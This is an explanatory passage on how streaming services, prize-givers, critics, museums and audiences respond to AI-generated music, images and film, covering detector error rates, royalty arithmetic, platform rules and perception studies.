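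Deezer's researchers were the first to warn about the limits of such methods. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) trained a detector on 25,000 real tracks and on copies made by running those tracks through the parts of music models that compress and expand audio. Each copy had the same music as its original, so the detector could not succeed by learning, for example, that classical music is usually real. It was right 99.8 per cent of the time. But when the researchers shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, it identified fewer than 4 per cent of the copies from six of the nine models as artificial. It also failed on most kinds of model that it had not been trained on. It still classified real tracks as real after a pitch shift, so disguising music this way causes more missed tracks than false accusations. Afchar and colleagues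 compare maintaining a detector to maintaining antivirus software, which needs constant updates.

Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, designed their detector to handle changes of speed. Playing a track 10 per cent faster moves a peak at 8,000 hertz to 8,800 and one at 10,000 to 11,000. Both rise by the same ratio, so on a logarithmic scale the whole pattern moves by log 1.1. The detector slides a template along this scale to find the best match. The position of the match also shows how much the speed changed.

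Deezer claims that its live detection system misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that Deezer has published and found much higher error rates.

| Test of Deezer's published method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Generated tracks that it missed | 2.8% |
| Human tracks that it flagged as generated | 2.0% |
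| Human tracks from an unfamiliar collection that it flagged | 5.6% |
| Human songs remixed by a model that it took for human | 36.8% |
| Generated tracks with altered pitch and speed that it missed | 93.6% |

Deezer's live system may well do better than its method did in the tests by Liu and colleagues, which used ten-second excerpts and older versions of Suno. Deezer has access to far more music, has applied for patents on two methods, and labels whole albums to reduce errors. Two commercial detectors did worse than Deezer's method on ordinary tracks, and one of them, Resemble AI, flagged 70.8 per cent of the human tracks as AI-generated.

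Errors of this size would hardly affect the overall count. On a day with 90,000 generated tracks and 90,000 human ones, the detector would miss about 2,500 generated tracks and wrongly flag 1,800 human ones, and these errors would largely cancel out. But 1,800 human tracks would disappear from recommendations every day, compared with fewer than nine at the false-positive rate Deezer claims.

Another of Deezer's figures is much more sensitive to detection errors. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 per cent of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had a fully generated track in their playlists. If the detector wrongly flags 1 human-made song in 10,000, someone with 100 such songs has a 1 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent, the chance is 87 per cent. The reliability of the finding therefore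 depends on Deezer's own claim about false alarms.

Partly generated songs are even harder to detect. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) describes a system for telling whether a model made the vocals or the accompaniment. The system produces many false positives, and the paper recommends giving artists a way to appeal. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) proposes using watermarks, hidden signals that a generator adds to its output, to estimate how much synthetic music a service carries. The estimate could be used to check Deezer's count, but it would only cover generators that add a watermark.

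### What added streams cost other artists

Most large streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool. If an artist's music gets 1% of the service's total streams, it earns 1% of the pool.

If a pool of €10 million is divided among a billion streams, an artist's music with a million streams earns €10,000. If generated tracks add 20 million streams and the pool stays the same, total streams rise to 1.02 billion and the artist's music earns about €9,804. Everyone else's earnings also fall by just under 2 per cent. The generated tracks take about €196,000 in total, which is a good income for a few people using automated players.

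The example is close to Deezer's situation, because the added streams are about 2 per cent of the total. If Deezer removes 85 per cent of them as fraudulent, 3 million remain and the artist earns about €9,970. On a service that detects less fraud, the artist would earn closer to €9,804.

The formula doesn't include the number of uploads, so a million generated tracks that nobody plays don't reduce other artists' royalties, though they take up storage and clutter search results. The example also assumes that the added streams don't replace any others. If listeners switch from human to generated music, the losses could be very uneven. For example, a pianist who records music for sleeping might lose half their streams while a famous singer loses none.

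### Why the rules differ

| Service or chart | How it treats generated music |
|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Bans it |
| Tidal | Allows it, but pays no royalties for fully generated releases |
| Deezer | Labels it, does not recommend it and pays nothing for fraudulent streams |
| Spotify | Labels artists with generated identities and does not recommend them by default |
| Apple Music and Amazon | Use labels |
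| YouTube | Requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic material and denies advertising income to mass-produced videos |
| Billboard | Uses Deezer's detector to identify generated songs in its charts |
| Sweden's official chart | Excludes songs that are mainly generated |

Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* describes Bandcamp and Tidal as stricter than Deezer. Bandcamp sells music directly to fans, many of whom go there to support a particular musician, so it would gain little from generated tracks and could lose its reputation. 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* reports that Tidal also bars fully generated uploads from direct sale to fans. This removes the reward for uploading such tracks but still lets people listen to them. Deezer has also said it will delete generated tracks used for fraud or not played for six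 months. By the end of 2026, it plans to let users hide all generated music from search results.

Spotify's rule is the most unusual because it depends on whether the artist appears to be human. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) reported in August that the company was asking artists to declare whether they were real people. Since September, an "AI Persona" badge has marked profiles whose identity seems to be generated. Staff check profiles with larger audiences for realistic generated faces, and artists can appeal. Spotify says the badge is about identity, "not about how the music was made".

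The rule therefore produces some odd results. Spotify will not by default recommend music by a guitarist who plays every note but uses a realistic AI-generated face as their public image, but someone who generates a hundred songs and releases them under their own name and photograph can avoid the badge. Spotify also tries to keep "low-effort content" out of its recommendations and invites artists to credit AI for vocals, lyrics or production, though these credits are voluntary.

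The rule is still defensible, because a reviewer can usually establish whether a singer exists, whereas AI use in a song is often a matter of degree. Spotify also wants to keep the many musicians who use AI for part of their work, and says it won't rank tracks lower because an artist disclosed this. It pays the same royalties whatever tools an artist used. Anyone who clones a singer's voice needs the singer's permission.

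Spotify filters for spam separately. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*, it looks for mass uploads, duplicates with altered details and tracks that last just over 30 seconds, long enough to earn a royalty. Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026) reports that Spotify had left 50 million tracks out of recommendations by October 2026. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) repeats the figure of 75 million deleted tracks, but Spotify had already given that figure in autumn 2025, and it covers all spam, whether or not a model made it.

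YouTube has more trouble deciding what to restrict because it carries every kind of video. It has required creators to disclose realistic synthetic material since 2024, and in 2025 it clarified that it does not share advertising income with makers of mass-produced videos. Its chief executive made "managing AI slop" a priority for 2026, according to a headline that *Dream machine* cites.

Chart compilers face a different choice, because charts are supposed to report what people buy and play. In November 2025, a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country act, topped Billboard's country downloads chart, which can take only a few thousand sales. In January 2026, the record-industry body IFPI Sweden excluded a largely AI-generated folk-pop song from the national chart, even though it was among the most played songs in the country. Excluding such songs makes a chart a less accurate record of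 listening. But a place in the chart also brings attention from radio stations and labels, and the Swedish industry chose to keep that attention for songs made mainly by people.

### Stock images and galleries

Stock-image agencies, which license pictures to publishers and advertisers, are visual art's closest equivalent to streaming services. Getty Images stopped accepting generated pictures in September 2022 because of doubts about their legal status. Shutterstock also does not accept them from contributors. Adobe Stock accepts them if the contributor labels them and has the necessary rights.

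Getty and Shutterstock both sell access to their own image generators, so they don't object to generated pictures as such. Getty trained its generator on pictures from its own library and promises customers legal protection if someone challenges the results. It can't easily promise this for a picture a stranger made with an unknown model. The ban also means customers who want a generated picture have to buy it from Getty, and photographers lose one way of competing with the agency.

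A gallery has less need of a written rule because its staff choose each artist. It has room for only a few exhibitions a year, however many pictures people generate. Galleries are also where people in an art world meet informally and build networks. Kirchberg and Zembylas recount that Diana Crane, a sociologist who studied New York's avant-garde from the 1940s to the 1980s, stressed this role. Sending a gallery many generated pictures does not build those connections, but an artist who already has them can use a model and still exhibit.

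### Do gatekeepers lose power or gain it?

Crane distinguished between gatekeepers who finance the making of a work and those who control how it spreads and how people judge it. The prediction that gatekeepers will lose power because anyone can now make and release a song is largely right about those who finance songs. The prediction that they will gain power, because listeners need more help choosing as the number of songs grows, is a better fit for the streaming services that distribute music.

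Most songs used to need a label's money to reach a professional standard. Now that a song costs almost nothing to make, labels have lost much of the power this gave them, though they can still pay for promotion. Streaming services have gained some of that power. Deezer receives 180,000 tracks on a peak day. Assuming three minutes a track, more than 1,100 people would each have to listen for eight hours to hear them all. No listener can search through that many, so a track that the service does not recommend has little chance unless people hear about it elsewhere. Spotify left 50 million tracks out of its recommendations without having to ask the uploaders or the audience.

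Deezer's figures fit the second prediction, since generated tracks are about half of peak-day uploads but at most 3 per cent of streams. The figures don't prove it, because most songs by unknown artists also go unheard, and the generated tracks might have failed even if Deezer had recommended them. Streaming services could test this fairly by recommending generated songs to some listeners at random and hiding them from others, but they have not published any such results.

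The history of painting also gives reason to doubt that easier access leaves an art without gatekeepers. In nineteenth-century Paris, the jury of the official Salon controlled which painters the public saw. Kirchberg and Zembylas summarise a study by Harrison and Cynthia White, who found that the Impressionists got around the jury with the help of dealers, who sold their pictures, and critics, who explained them. By the end of the 1880s this system had replaced the old one, and the painters depended on dealers and critics instead of the jury.

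The Paris dealers backed particular painters, and Hirsch's record companies judged which songs might sell. Deezer and Spotify instead exclude whole categories of music because of how someone made it or who seems to be performing it, usually without a person hearing the song. This is the only affordable way to sort so many tracks, but it doesn't help listeners find the good songs among those that remain. It also gives uploaders a reason to disguise generated music as human, which they can do by changing the pitch or adding a photograph of a real person.

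## Critics, prizes and museums

A streaming service can distribute a song without anyone thinking it is good. Lasting reputation, which Bourdieu called consecration, depends on critics, prize-givers and museums. Sociologists and network scientists have measured this process in film and visual art, mostly with data from before generative models. Their results help explain why only a minority of people who make art with these models win recognition.

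### Who wins the prizes in Hollywood

Hollywood's main honours come from peers, meaning other people in the film business, who vote for the Oscars and the guilds' awards, and from societies of critics, which choose their own winners. In *Insiders, Outsiders, and the Struggle for Consecration in Cultural Fields*, Cattani, Ferriani and Allison (2014) asked whether peers and critics favour the same people. They linked everyone who had worked on the same film, using 2,297 films that the major studios and their subsidiaries released between 1992 and 2004. An algorithm divided this network into a core of people with many ties to one another and a periphery of people with few. About 346 of more than 12,000 people were ever in the core.

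Cattani and colleagues compared people eligible for the same award in the same year. Those in the periphery had 71 per cent lower odds of a nomination or prize from peers than those in the core, and 40 per cent lower odds from critics. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, including each person's earlier awards, their teammates' awards and the film's genre, the gap was still 60 per cent among peers but disappeared among critics. In one further model, which also adjusted for unmeasured differences between films, people in the periphery had twice the odds of recognition from critics that people in the core had.

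Critics are therefore more open to outsiders than peers are, but less so than they appear in the adjusted figures, because the adjustment removes the disadvantage of having won nothing before, which is a large part of being an outsider. Among the critics' societies, Boston's, made up mainly of freelancers, clearly favoured outsiders. The more prestigious National Society of Film Critics leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant. The four societies together showed no preference, so those in New York and Los Angeles probably leaned towards insiders.

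Peers have an interest in preserving the standards that made their own careers, whereas a critic can gain a reputation by discovering someone. Quentin Tarantino, who had worked in a video shop, received nothing from the Academy or the guilds for *Reservoir Dogs* (1992), but critics at film festivals praised it, and he got $8 million to make *Pulp Fiction*. Peer groups can also change their standards as newcomers join, as the academy that awards the Grammys did when it accepted rock and rap after first resisting them.

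Every film in the study had a major distributor, so even its outsiders had substantial connections in the film business. Someone who generates a film at home starts with far fewer.

A person's collaborators matter too. In *I'd Like to Thank the Academy, Team Spillovers, and Network Centrality*, Rossman, Esparza and Bonacich (2009) studied 147,908 performances in films eligible for the Oscars between 1936 and 2005. They measured an actor's status by who appeared below them in the credits, with stars counting for more than bit players. They measured the actor's team by how many of the co-stars, writers and directors already had Oscar nominations.

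In their model, a typical actor has about a 0.6 per cent chance of a nomination in a typical film and a 4.4 per cent chance in a film with an exceptionally strong team. An exceptional actor has a 1 to 5 per cent chance in a typical film, depending on which advantages one counts, and about a 24 per cent chance with an exceptional team. Robert Forster, for example, had spent much of his career in television and low-budget horror and crime films before he was nominated for *Jackie Brown* (1997), which Tarantino directed with Robert De Niro and Samuel L. Jackson also in the cast.

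To check whether strong teams simply choose better actors, Rossman and colleagues compared films within each nominated actor's career, up to the first nomination. Actors were still more likely to be nominated when they worked with a stronger team. It is harder to tell whether teammates contribute skill or prestige. During the Hollywood blacklist, some banned screenwriters worked secretly under other people's names, so they could contribute skill but not prestige. Actors in their films still seemed to benefit, but there were too few cases to be sure. A generative model may supply some of a missing collaborator's skill, but not the prestige of earlier nominations.

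### An artist's first five exhibitions

In visual art, an artist's reputation depends heavily on where they first exhibit. In *Quantifying reputation and success in art* (2018), Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues reconstructed the exhibition histories of 496,354 artists between 1980 and 2016. They linked two venues whenever an artist showed at one and then at the other. They ranked a venue highly if it had strong links to other highly ranked venues, much as a search engine ranks web pages. The rankings agreed well with experts' grades for the venues.

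The table compares artists whose first five exhibitions were, on average, at venues in the top 20 per cent with those who started in the bottom 40 per cent. The last two rows cover only artists with long exhibition records.

| Outcome | Started at high-ranked venues | Started at low-ranked venues |
|---|---|---|
| Still exhibiting ten years later | 39% | 14% |
| Most recent five exhibitions at high-ranked venues | 58.6% | 10.2% |
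| Average of artists' highest gallery prices | $193,064 | $40,476 |

ArtsJournal's *Identification please* (2018) objects that these figures do not show why early success lasts. Prestigious galleries may advance artists' careers, or they may be good at spotting artists who would have succeeded anyway. Fraiberger and colleagues give a partial answer by showing that artists' starting points differ by country of birth. If talent does not, as they assume, access must explain some of the difference. But art education and money also vary between countries, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to galleries.

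The 240 artists who rose from low-ranked venues to high-ranked ones did so within ten years. Of their first five exhibitions, 70 per cent were at different venues, compared with 49 per cent for artists who didn't rise. An artist who works with generative models may therefore do better to show in several kinds of gallery than to stay on the AI art circuit, although the study did not test this.

### How Americans came to see film as art

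A whole art form can also gain standing. *Intellectualization and Art World Development* (Baumann, 2001) traces how film did so in the United States. People had argued since film's first decades that it was an art, but most Americans regarded it as entertainment until the late 1950s and 1960s.

Part of the change came from outside film, as television took over as the everyday entertainment and more Americans went to university, which enlarged the audience for serious films. Film also acquired its own institutions when festivals multiplied and universities began to teach it. Directors gained more control as the old studio system declined. Europeans already treated some films as art, and American critics and distributors learned from them.

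Critics also found a way to explain what made a film art. They borrowed terms from writing about painting and literature, looked for hidden meanings and treated the director as an *auteur*, or author, whose personality showed across several films. This let them take Alfred Hitchcock seriously, even though he made thrillers, which had been a disreputable genre.

Baumann's account suggests that, to be accepted as art, a new form needs favourable outside conditions, institutions that support it, and critics who can explain why its works are good. Good works alone are not enough, though it would have been hard to argue that film was art without them.

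Television made cinema seem more exclusive by taking over its role as mass entertainment. Generative art is at a disadvantage by comparison, because image generators let anyone easily produce pictures that resemble an artist's work. Artists who use models must therefore explain how their own pictures differ.

### Conferences and companies as patrons

Much of the early institutional support for machine-learning art came from computing, as it had for computer art in the 1960s. *Creative ML Assemblages* (Shelby, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) describes how artists of that decade depended on engineers, because a computer filled a room and only large institutions could afford one. In 1966 two Bell Labs engineers and the artists Robert Rauschenberg and Robert Whitman founded Experiments in Art and Technology to help artists and engineers work together. The collaborations gave artists new means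 of expression and might give the engineers' employers products and patents.

The art world's interest in computer art came and went. London held an important exhibition in 1968 and New York in 1970, but galleries usually showed computer art apart from other art. Some critics accused the artists of opportunism for working with companies and institutions that served the Cold War military. A few opponents attacked artists or sabotaged their computers.

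Artists who took up machine learning in the 2010s again relied on technology companies and researchers. In 2015, Google released DeepDream, a program that fills pictures with hallucinatory patterns. A San Francisco arts foundation and Google's research division then held an exhibition of the results. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading meeting for researchers who work on images, has held a juried art show since 2018.

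Shelby and colleagues call such research communities brokers between art and engineering. These communities favour artists with connections, as Burgdorf and colleagues also noted, and especially artists with technical training, who can publish a method as a research paper and give talks about it.

Artists can use this patronage to criticise the technology. Nouf Aljowaysir's *Salaf*, a winning work in CVPR's 2021 show, began with her frustration that AI systems failed to recognise the faces of Bedouin people. She erased the figures from stereotyped images of the Middle East and trained a model on what remained. The resulting photographs have ghostly gaps where people should be.

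Like Burgdorf and colleagues, Shelby and colleagues complain that researchers reward technical novelty. They add that social commentary and collaboration get little credit. Their account is plausible but rests on limited evidence. The five authors, three of whom worked for Google or Fujitsu, mapped the field from their own experience and earlier studies. Their example of a well-connected artist is hypothetical, and they did not measure how connections affected selection for any show.

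Companies have since become more direct patrons. Runway, which sells a video generator, started an AI film festival in 2023 and by 2025 was showing the finalists at Lincoln Center in New York. The festival gives film-makers an audience and prizes. But Runway benefits when people admire films made with AI, so its prizes are less convincing evidence of quality than those of an organisation with no commercial interest in AI.

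### From Belamy to the protests of 2026

Machine-learning art first drew wide publicity in October 2018, when Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times the top estimate. Artists disputed who deserved the credit, and many people who knew the technology thought the picture unremarkable. In Bourdieu's terms, the sale brought economic capital but little symbolic capital.

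In November 2022 the Museum of Modern Art in New York, among the most prestigious venues for art, installed Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised*, a huge moving image generated by a model trained on records of the museum's collection. The museum acquired the work the following year. But *New York* magazine ran Jerry Saltz's review under the headline "MoMA's Glorified Lava Lamp". Critics may be more open to outsiders than peers are, but they do not automatically welcome a new technique, particularly when a powerful museum has already done so.

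In early 2025 Christie's held *Augmented Intelligence*, a sale devoted to art made with AI. More than 6,000 people signed an open letter asking Christie's to cancel the sale, because many of the works came from models trained on copyrighted art without permission. Christie's replied that the artists had mostly used their own material. The auction went ahead and brought in about $729,000, more than Christie's had expected but less than twice the price of *Belamy*. That September, Christie's closed its digital art department and moved digital art into its ordinary contemporary sales. The change could mean that digital art no longer needed special treatment or that it did not sell well enough to justify a department.

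Exhibitions continued to grow. The Jeu de Paume in Paris held a large show about art and AI in 2025, and Art Basel gave digital art its own section at the Miami Beach fair in December. Anadol and Efsun Erkılıç founded Dataland, a museum of AI art in Los Angeles, and planned to open it in 2026.

Opposition also grew. In January 2026 a student at the University of Alaska Fairbanks tore another student's AI-assisted pictures from a gallery wall and chewed them up. The same month, after artists complained, San Diego Comic-Con barred AI-made work from its art show, where it had previously let people display such work but not sell it.

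Machine-learning art now meets Baumann's condition of having institutions, but the case for it is stronger for some artists than for others. Critics established film directors as authors by tracing their decisions from film to film. They can do the same with Anna Ridler, who photographed and labelled tulips herself, but they have much less to discuss when someone picks one good picture from a hundred generated ones. Some artists who use models may therefore gain standing even if generated pictures in general do not.

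### What the Oscars and Grammys require

Prize organisers need rules before anyone enters, so they have had to be more explicit about AI than museums. In its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, announced in 2025, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences stated that generative tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. It asked voters to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship".

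*Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) made the Academy's rules stricter for films released in 2026. An acting role is eligible only if it appears in the film's legal billing and is "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy can ask film-makers for more information about their use of generative AI and about human authorship, so it relies partly on what they disclose before its voters judge the work.

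Binns and Thomas (2026) point out in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that the Academy's rules do not ban AI, and quote its president, Lynette Howell Taylor, who wants humans to remain at the centre. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) reports the Academy's explanation that its rules have always evolved with technology, including sound, colour and computer-generated imagery. The comparison is limited, because none of those technologies raised the question of whether a nominated performer was a person.

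The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, the synthetic performer, from nomination, but it does not bar a film from other awards for including such a character. The rule is harder to apply when software alters a human performance. Adrien Brody won the 2025 Oscar for best actor for *The Brutalist*, in which software adjusted some of his Hungarian sounds. He plainly performed the role, but the published summary of the rules gives no limit on such alteration.

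The Academy's writing rule has the same difficulty. *The Last Screenwriter* (2024), whose makers credited its script to ChatGPT, would clearly fail, but a writer who asked a chatbot for ten versions of a scene and rewrote one of them might pass. The Academy couldn't settle such a case from the finished script alone, so it would need drafts or an honest answer from the writer.

Michigan Public's *And the award goes to AI ft. humans* (2023) reported that the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, had set out its rule on AI that year. According to the wording given by MyJoyOnline, only human creators can win, and a work with no human authorship is ineligible. Music with some AI-generated material can enter if the human contribution is meaningful and relevant to the category. A song with human-written words and melody but a generated voice, for example, could qualify for a songwriting award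 but not for a singing one. The academy's chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., called the Grammy "the human award" and said it would not go to someone who had only prompted a model.

In practice, the rule allows considerable use of technology. The Beatles' "Now and Then" won a Grammy in 2025, though engineers had used machine learning to extract John Lennon's original vocal from an old demo, not to generate a new one.

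We Rave You's *Recording Academy addresses AI concerns in its new guidelines* (2026) reports that the academy has set no technical or numerical standard for a significant human contribution and has acknowledged difficulties with transparency and enforcement. TechRepublic's *Grammys' New AI Guidelines Seek Authenticity But Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds the guidelines confusing. Artists have good reason to want clearer guidelines, but a numerical standard would be easy to get around. For example, if humans had to write half the notes, a producer could generate the memorable half with AI and write the rest.

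Members of both academies work in the fields they judge and would lose work if models replaced them, so they have a personal interest in excluding AI. The rules can still be justified, because a prize for human achievement needs some way to exclude other work. But an AI performance may be rejected for reasons other than its artistic quality.

### Festivals and photography prizes

Each film festival sets its own rules on AI. Under the 2026 Oscar rules, a film in a language other than English can qualify for the international award by winning the top prize at Cannes, Venice or Berlin, or a specified prize at Busan, Sundance or Toronto. Previously, a country had to submit it. A festival jury can therefore help a partly AI-generated film reach the Oscars, but it cannot make a synthetic actor eligible for an acting award.

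Judges at photography competitions have been unable to tell generated pictures from photographs. In 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with a generated image, then refused the prize. He said he had entered to find out whether competitions were prepared for such pictures. The following year, the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo that appeared to have no head in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. The jury gave it third place and the public voted it the winner, but the organisers disqualified him after he revealed that it was a real photograph.

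World Press Photo, the best-known competition for news photographs, does not accept generated images or AI tools that add content to a photograph. It asks entrants who reach the later rounds for the original camera files, which specialists compare with the submitted pictures. This rule is justifiably stricter than those of the Oscars and Grammys, because people rely on news photographs as evidence of what happened, whereas a film can be invented and still deserve a prize. The rule is also easier to enforce because a camera normally saves an original file, while a screenwriter may have nothing comparable.

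### Can software do a critic's job?

Ahmed Elgammal and Babak Saleh, computer scientists then at Rutgers University, tried to measure creativity automatically in *Quantifying Creativity in Art Networks* (2015). They defined a creative painting as one that differs from earlier paintings and influences later ones. Their program represents each painting's visual features as numbers and compares the painting with earlier ones. If two paintings are very similar, the program transfers credit from the later one to the earlier one, treating the earlier one as an influence. If they are very different, it transfers credit from the earlier one to the later one for originality.

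The program then calculates all the scores together. In simplified form, the score of painting *i* is:

Cᵢ = (1 − a) ÷ N + a × Σ wᵢⱼCⱼ

Here *N* is the number of paintings, wᵢⱼ is the share of painting *j*'s credit that goes to painting *i*, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the links matter. The sum covers all the other paintings. Credit from a high-scoring painting counts more, as in Fraiberger and colleagues' ranking of galleries.

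To test the measure, Elgammal and Saleh gave paintings false dates. Moving modern paintings back several centuries generally raised their scores, and moving old paintings forward generally lowered them. The scores therefore depend on a painting's date, as they should, since a Cubist painting would have been far more surprising in 1600. But the test doesn't show whether the scores match anyone's judgment of creativity.

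Visual similarity is also weak evidence of influence. Two painters may make similar pictures without seeing each other's work, and an artist may borrow an idea from another's work without copying its appearance. Shelby and colleagues object that such measures ignore the artist's prestige, the viewers' knowledge and feelings, and the past exclusion of some artists. A collection of famous paintings reflects the choices of earlier critics and museums, so the program cannot discover artists whose work was not kept.

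A bigger problem for an automatic critic is that a new painting hasn't yet influenced any others. The program can only score it on how much it differs from earlier paintings, and a meaningless picture can differ a great deal. Critics do their most important work at this stage, before anyone knows what other artists will take from the painting.

In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) tried involving the art world in evaluating image generators. They brought together three artists and three commentators (an art historian, an architectural historian and a museum curator), all with expertise in the Persian Gulf region. The group discussed project ideas in one workshop, the artists experimented with image generators for several weeks, and the group considered the results in a second workshop.

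One artist added protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" to generated pictures of Persian carpets and ceramics. The graffiti blended in well, but the writing was gibberish. This reminded the curator of nineteenth-century European paintings in which artists imitated carpet patterns with squiggles. A program that scored spelling could have found the error, but the curator could explain why it mattered in a work about how outsiders see Iran. The artist then considered using the gibberish deliberately to criticise that history.

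The commentators also disagreed with a remedy that developers often propose for bias, which is to collect more data from cultures that their models represent badly. The art historian asked whether Iran might be entitled to keep some secrets from the technology. The historian and one of the artists developed the idea of a local archive that only certain people could use. Another artist preferred an open library that anyone could correct, like Wikipedia. This disagreement is about who should control the pictures, so a score for how accurately a model depicts Iran would not settle it.

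The study is small, and the researchers recruited people through their own professional networks. Some participants became co-authors, and several of the other authors worked at Google. No group of artists worked without the commentators, so it is impossible to say how much the discussions improved the art. The gibberish may be less of a problem with newer image generators, which handle lettering much better. The study still gives a good account of what a knowledgeable critic can contribute to an unfinished work.

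Publications have used AI for criticism and recommendations. In 2024 *The London Standard* printed an AI-generated review of a Van Gogh exhibition in the style of Brian Sewell, an art critic who had died in 2015. The following year, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list, compiled by a freelance writer with the help of AI, in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. These cases attracted attention because they were unusual or went wrong, so they reveal little about how often critics use a chatbot for research or a first draft, which readers would probably not notice.

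Software may well become good at describing and comparing works, but a judgment confers status only if other people trust it. Critics earn that trust over many years and can lose it by praising the wrong artist. *The London Standard* used Sewell's reputation for its AI-written review, though he had never seen the exhibition and could not object to the text.

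## How audiences respond

Critics and prize juries can make a work respected, but its popularity depends on the audience. Audience members also influence one another, so a hit doesn't simply show what most people would have liked on their own. An experiment published sixteen years before the first popular image generators demonstrates this most clearly.

### Eight charts from the same songs

Music Lab was a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts report what 14,341 visitors did there, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned visitors either to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors to a world also saw how often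 earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started from zero downloads, so each produced its own chart from the same songs and the same kind of people.

Salganik and colleagues measured how unequal the songs' success was with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| ÷ (2S × Σₖ mₖ)

Here *S* is the number of songs, mᵢ is song *i*'s share of all downloads, and the double sum adds up the differences between songs' shares. The result is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song out of many gets all the downloads. Three songs with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 0.2, while shares of 80, 15 and 5 per cent give 0.5. To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share in one world with its share in another and averaged the differences over all 28 pairs of worlds.

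Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who could not see the counts, and also less predictable. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. That order puts popular songs where people look first, so convenience may explain part of the increase. Songs that did best among people choosing alone rarely failed in the eight worlds, and the least popular rarely became hits, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability is why experts are so bad at picking hits. A song's success depends partly on early chance events, which no one can detect by listening to it.

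*Leading the Herd astray* describes a follow-up in which 12,207 people used a similar site after the researchers had inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity.

Automated plays might therefore help a generated song find real listeners, while a streaming service that keeps generated songs out of its charts and recommendations makes them harder to find. So a generated song's success or failure on such a service is not good evidence of how much people like generated music. It is more useful to ask separately whether people can recognise it, whether they mind it and what they choose.

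### Can people tell?

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) paired songs that Suno's users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists, collected before Suno existed. The 308 listeners in their analysis said whether AI had made the first song in each pair, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. When the songs were paired at random, people who picked one song were right 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the paired songs were similar, they were right 66 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent if the songs had lyrics. A listener comparing two similar songs can probably ignore the genre and concentrate on the voice and the sound, but outside a test people usually hear one song at a time.

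Even these figures overstate how well the listeners did, because they exclude the 43 per cent of answers that did not pick one song. Each pair contained exactly one generated song, so those answers were all wrong or undecided. Listeners identified the generated song in only about a third of all answers. People who had played an instrument for more than five years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services.

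*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) cites the press release for a 2025 survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. The headline figure was that 97 per cent of people can't tell generated music from human music. This is hard to interpret without knowing how the survey scored answers. If people had to identify three songs correctly to pass, for example, seven out of eight who guessed would fail. *Melody or Machine* (2025) instead asked listeners which of two songs sounded more realistic. Songs from some generators beat the human ones, so people who listen for realism may sometimes mistake a generated song for a human one.

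In the largest test of pictures, in late 2024, the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them generated, and asked readers to tell which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people and found that the median respondent classified 60 per cent of the pictures correctly. The generated pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were probably better than most generated pictures online. But readers of a blog that often discusses AI may be better than most people at recognising them.

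Chen and colleagues found that respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to think a person had made a picture when it was their favourite, after adjusting for differences between respondents and between pictures. The pattern held for every picture, generated or not. People may take their own pleasure as a sign of a human maker, or they may enjoy a picture more once they believe a human made it. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because respondents named a favourite only after judging whether a person had made each picture. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on poems, in which people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. That order gives some support to the first explanation, although readers may already have suspected who wrote a poem while rating it.

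In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent video clips, half of them real and half AI-generated. Viewers recognised 79 per cent of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture as AI-generated, but only 43 per cent of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from text. They judged the Veo clips real 57 per cent of the time, almost as often as the real clips (64 per cent). Each method used a different model and only six clips, so the test does not show which method is most convincing in general.

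On average, viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called fewer than half of the clips AI, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that viewers tend to assume a video is generated. They showed this suspicion mainly toward real nature footage, which they took for AI slightly more than half the time. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports an association between overconfidence in spotting generated videos and the intention to share videos.

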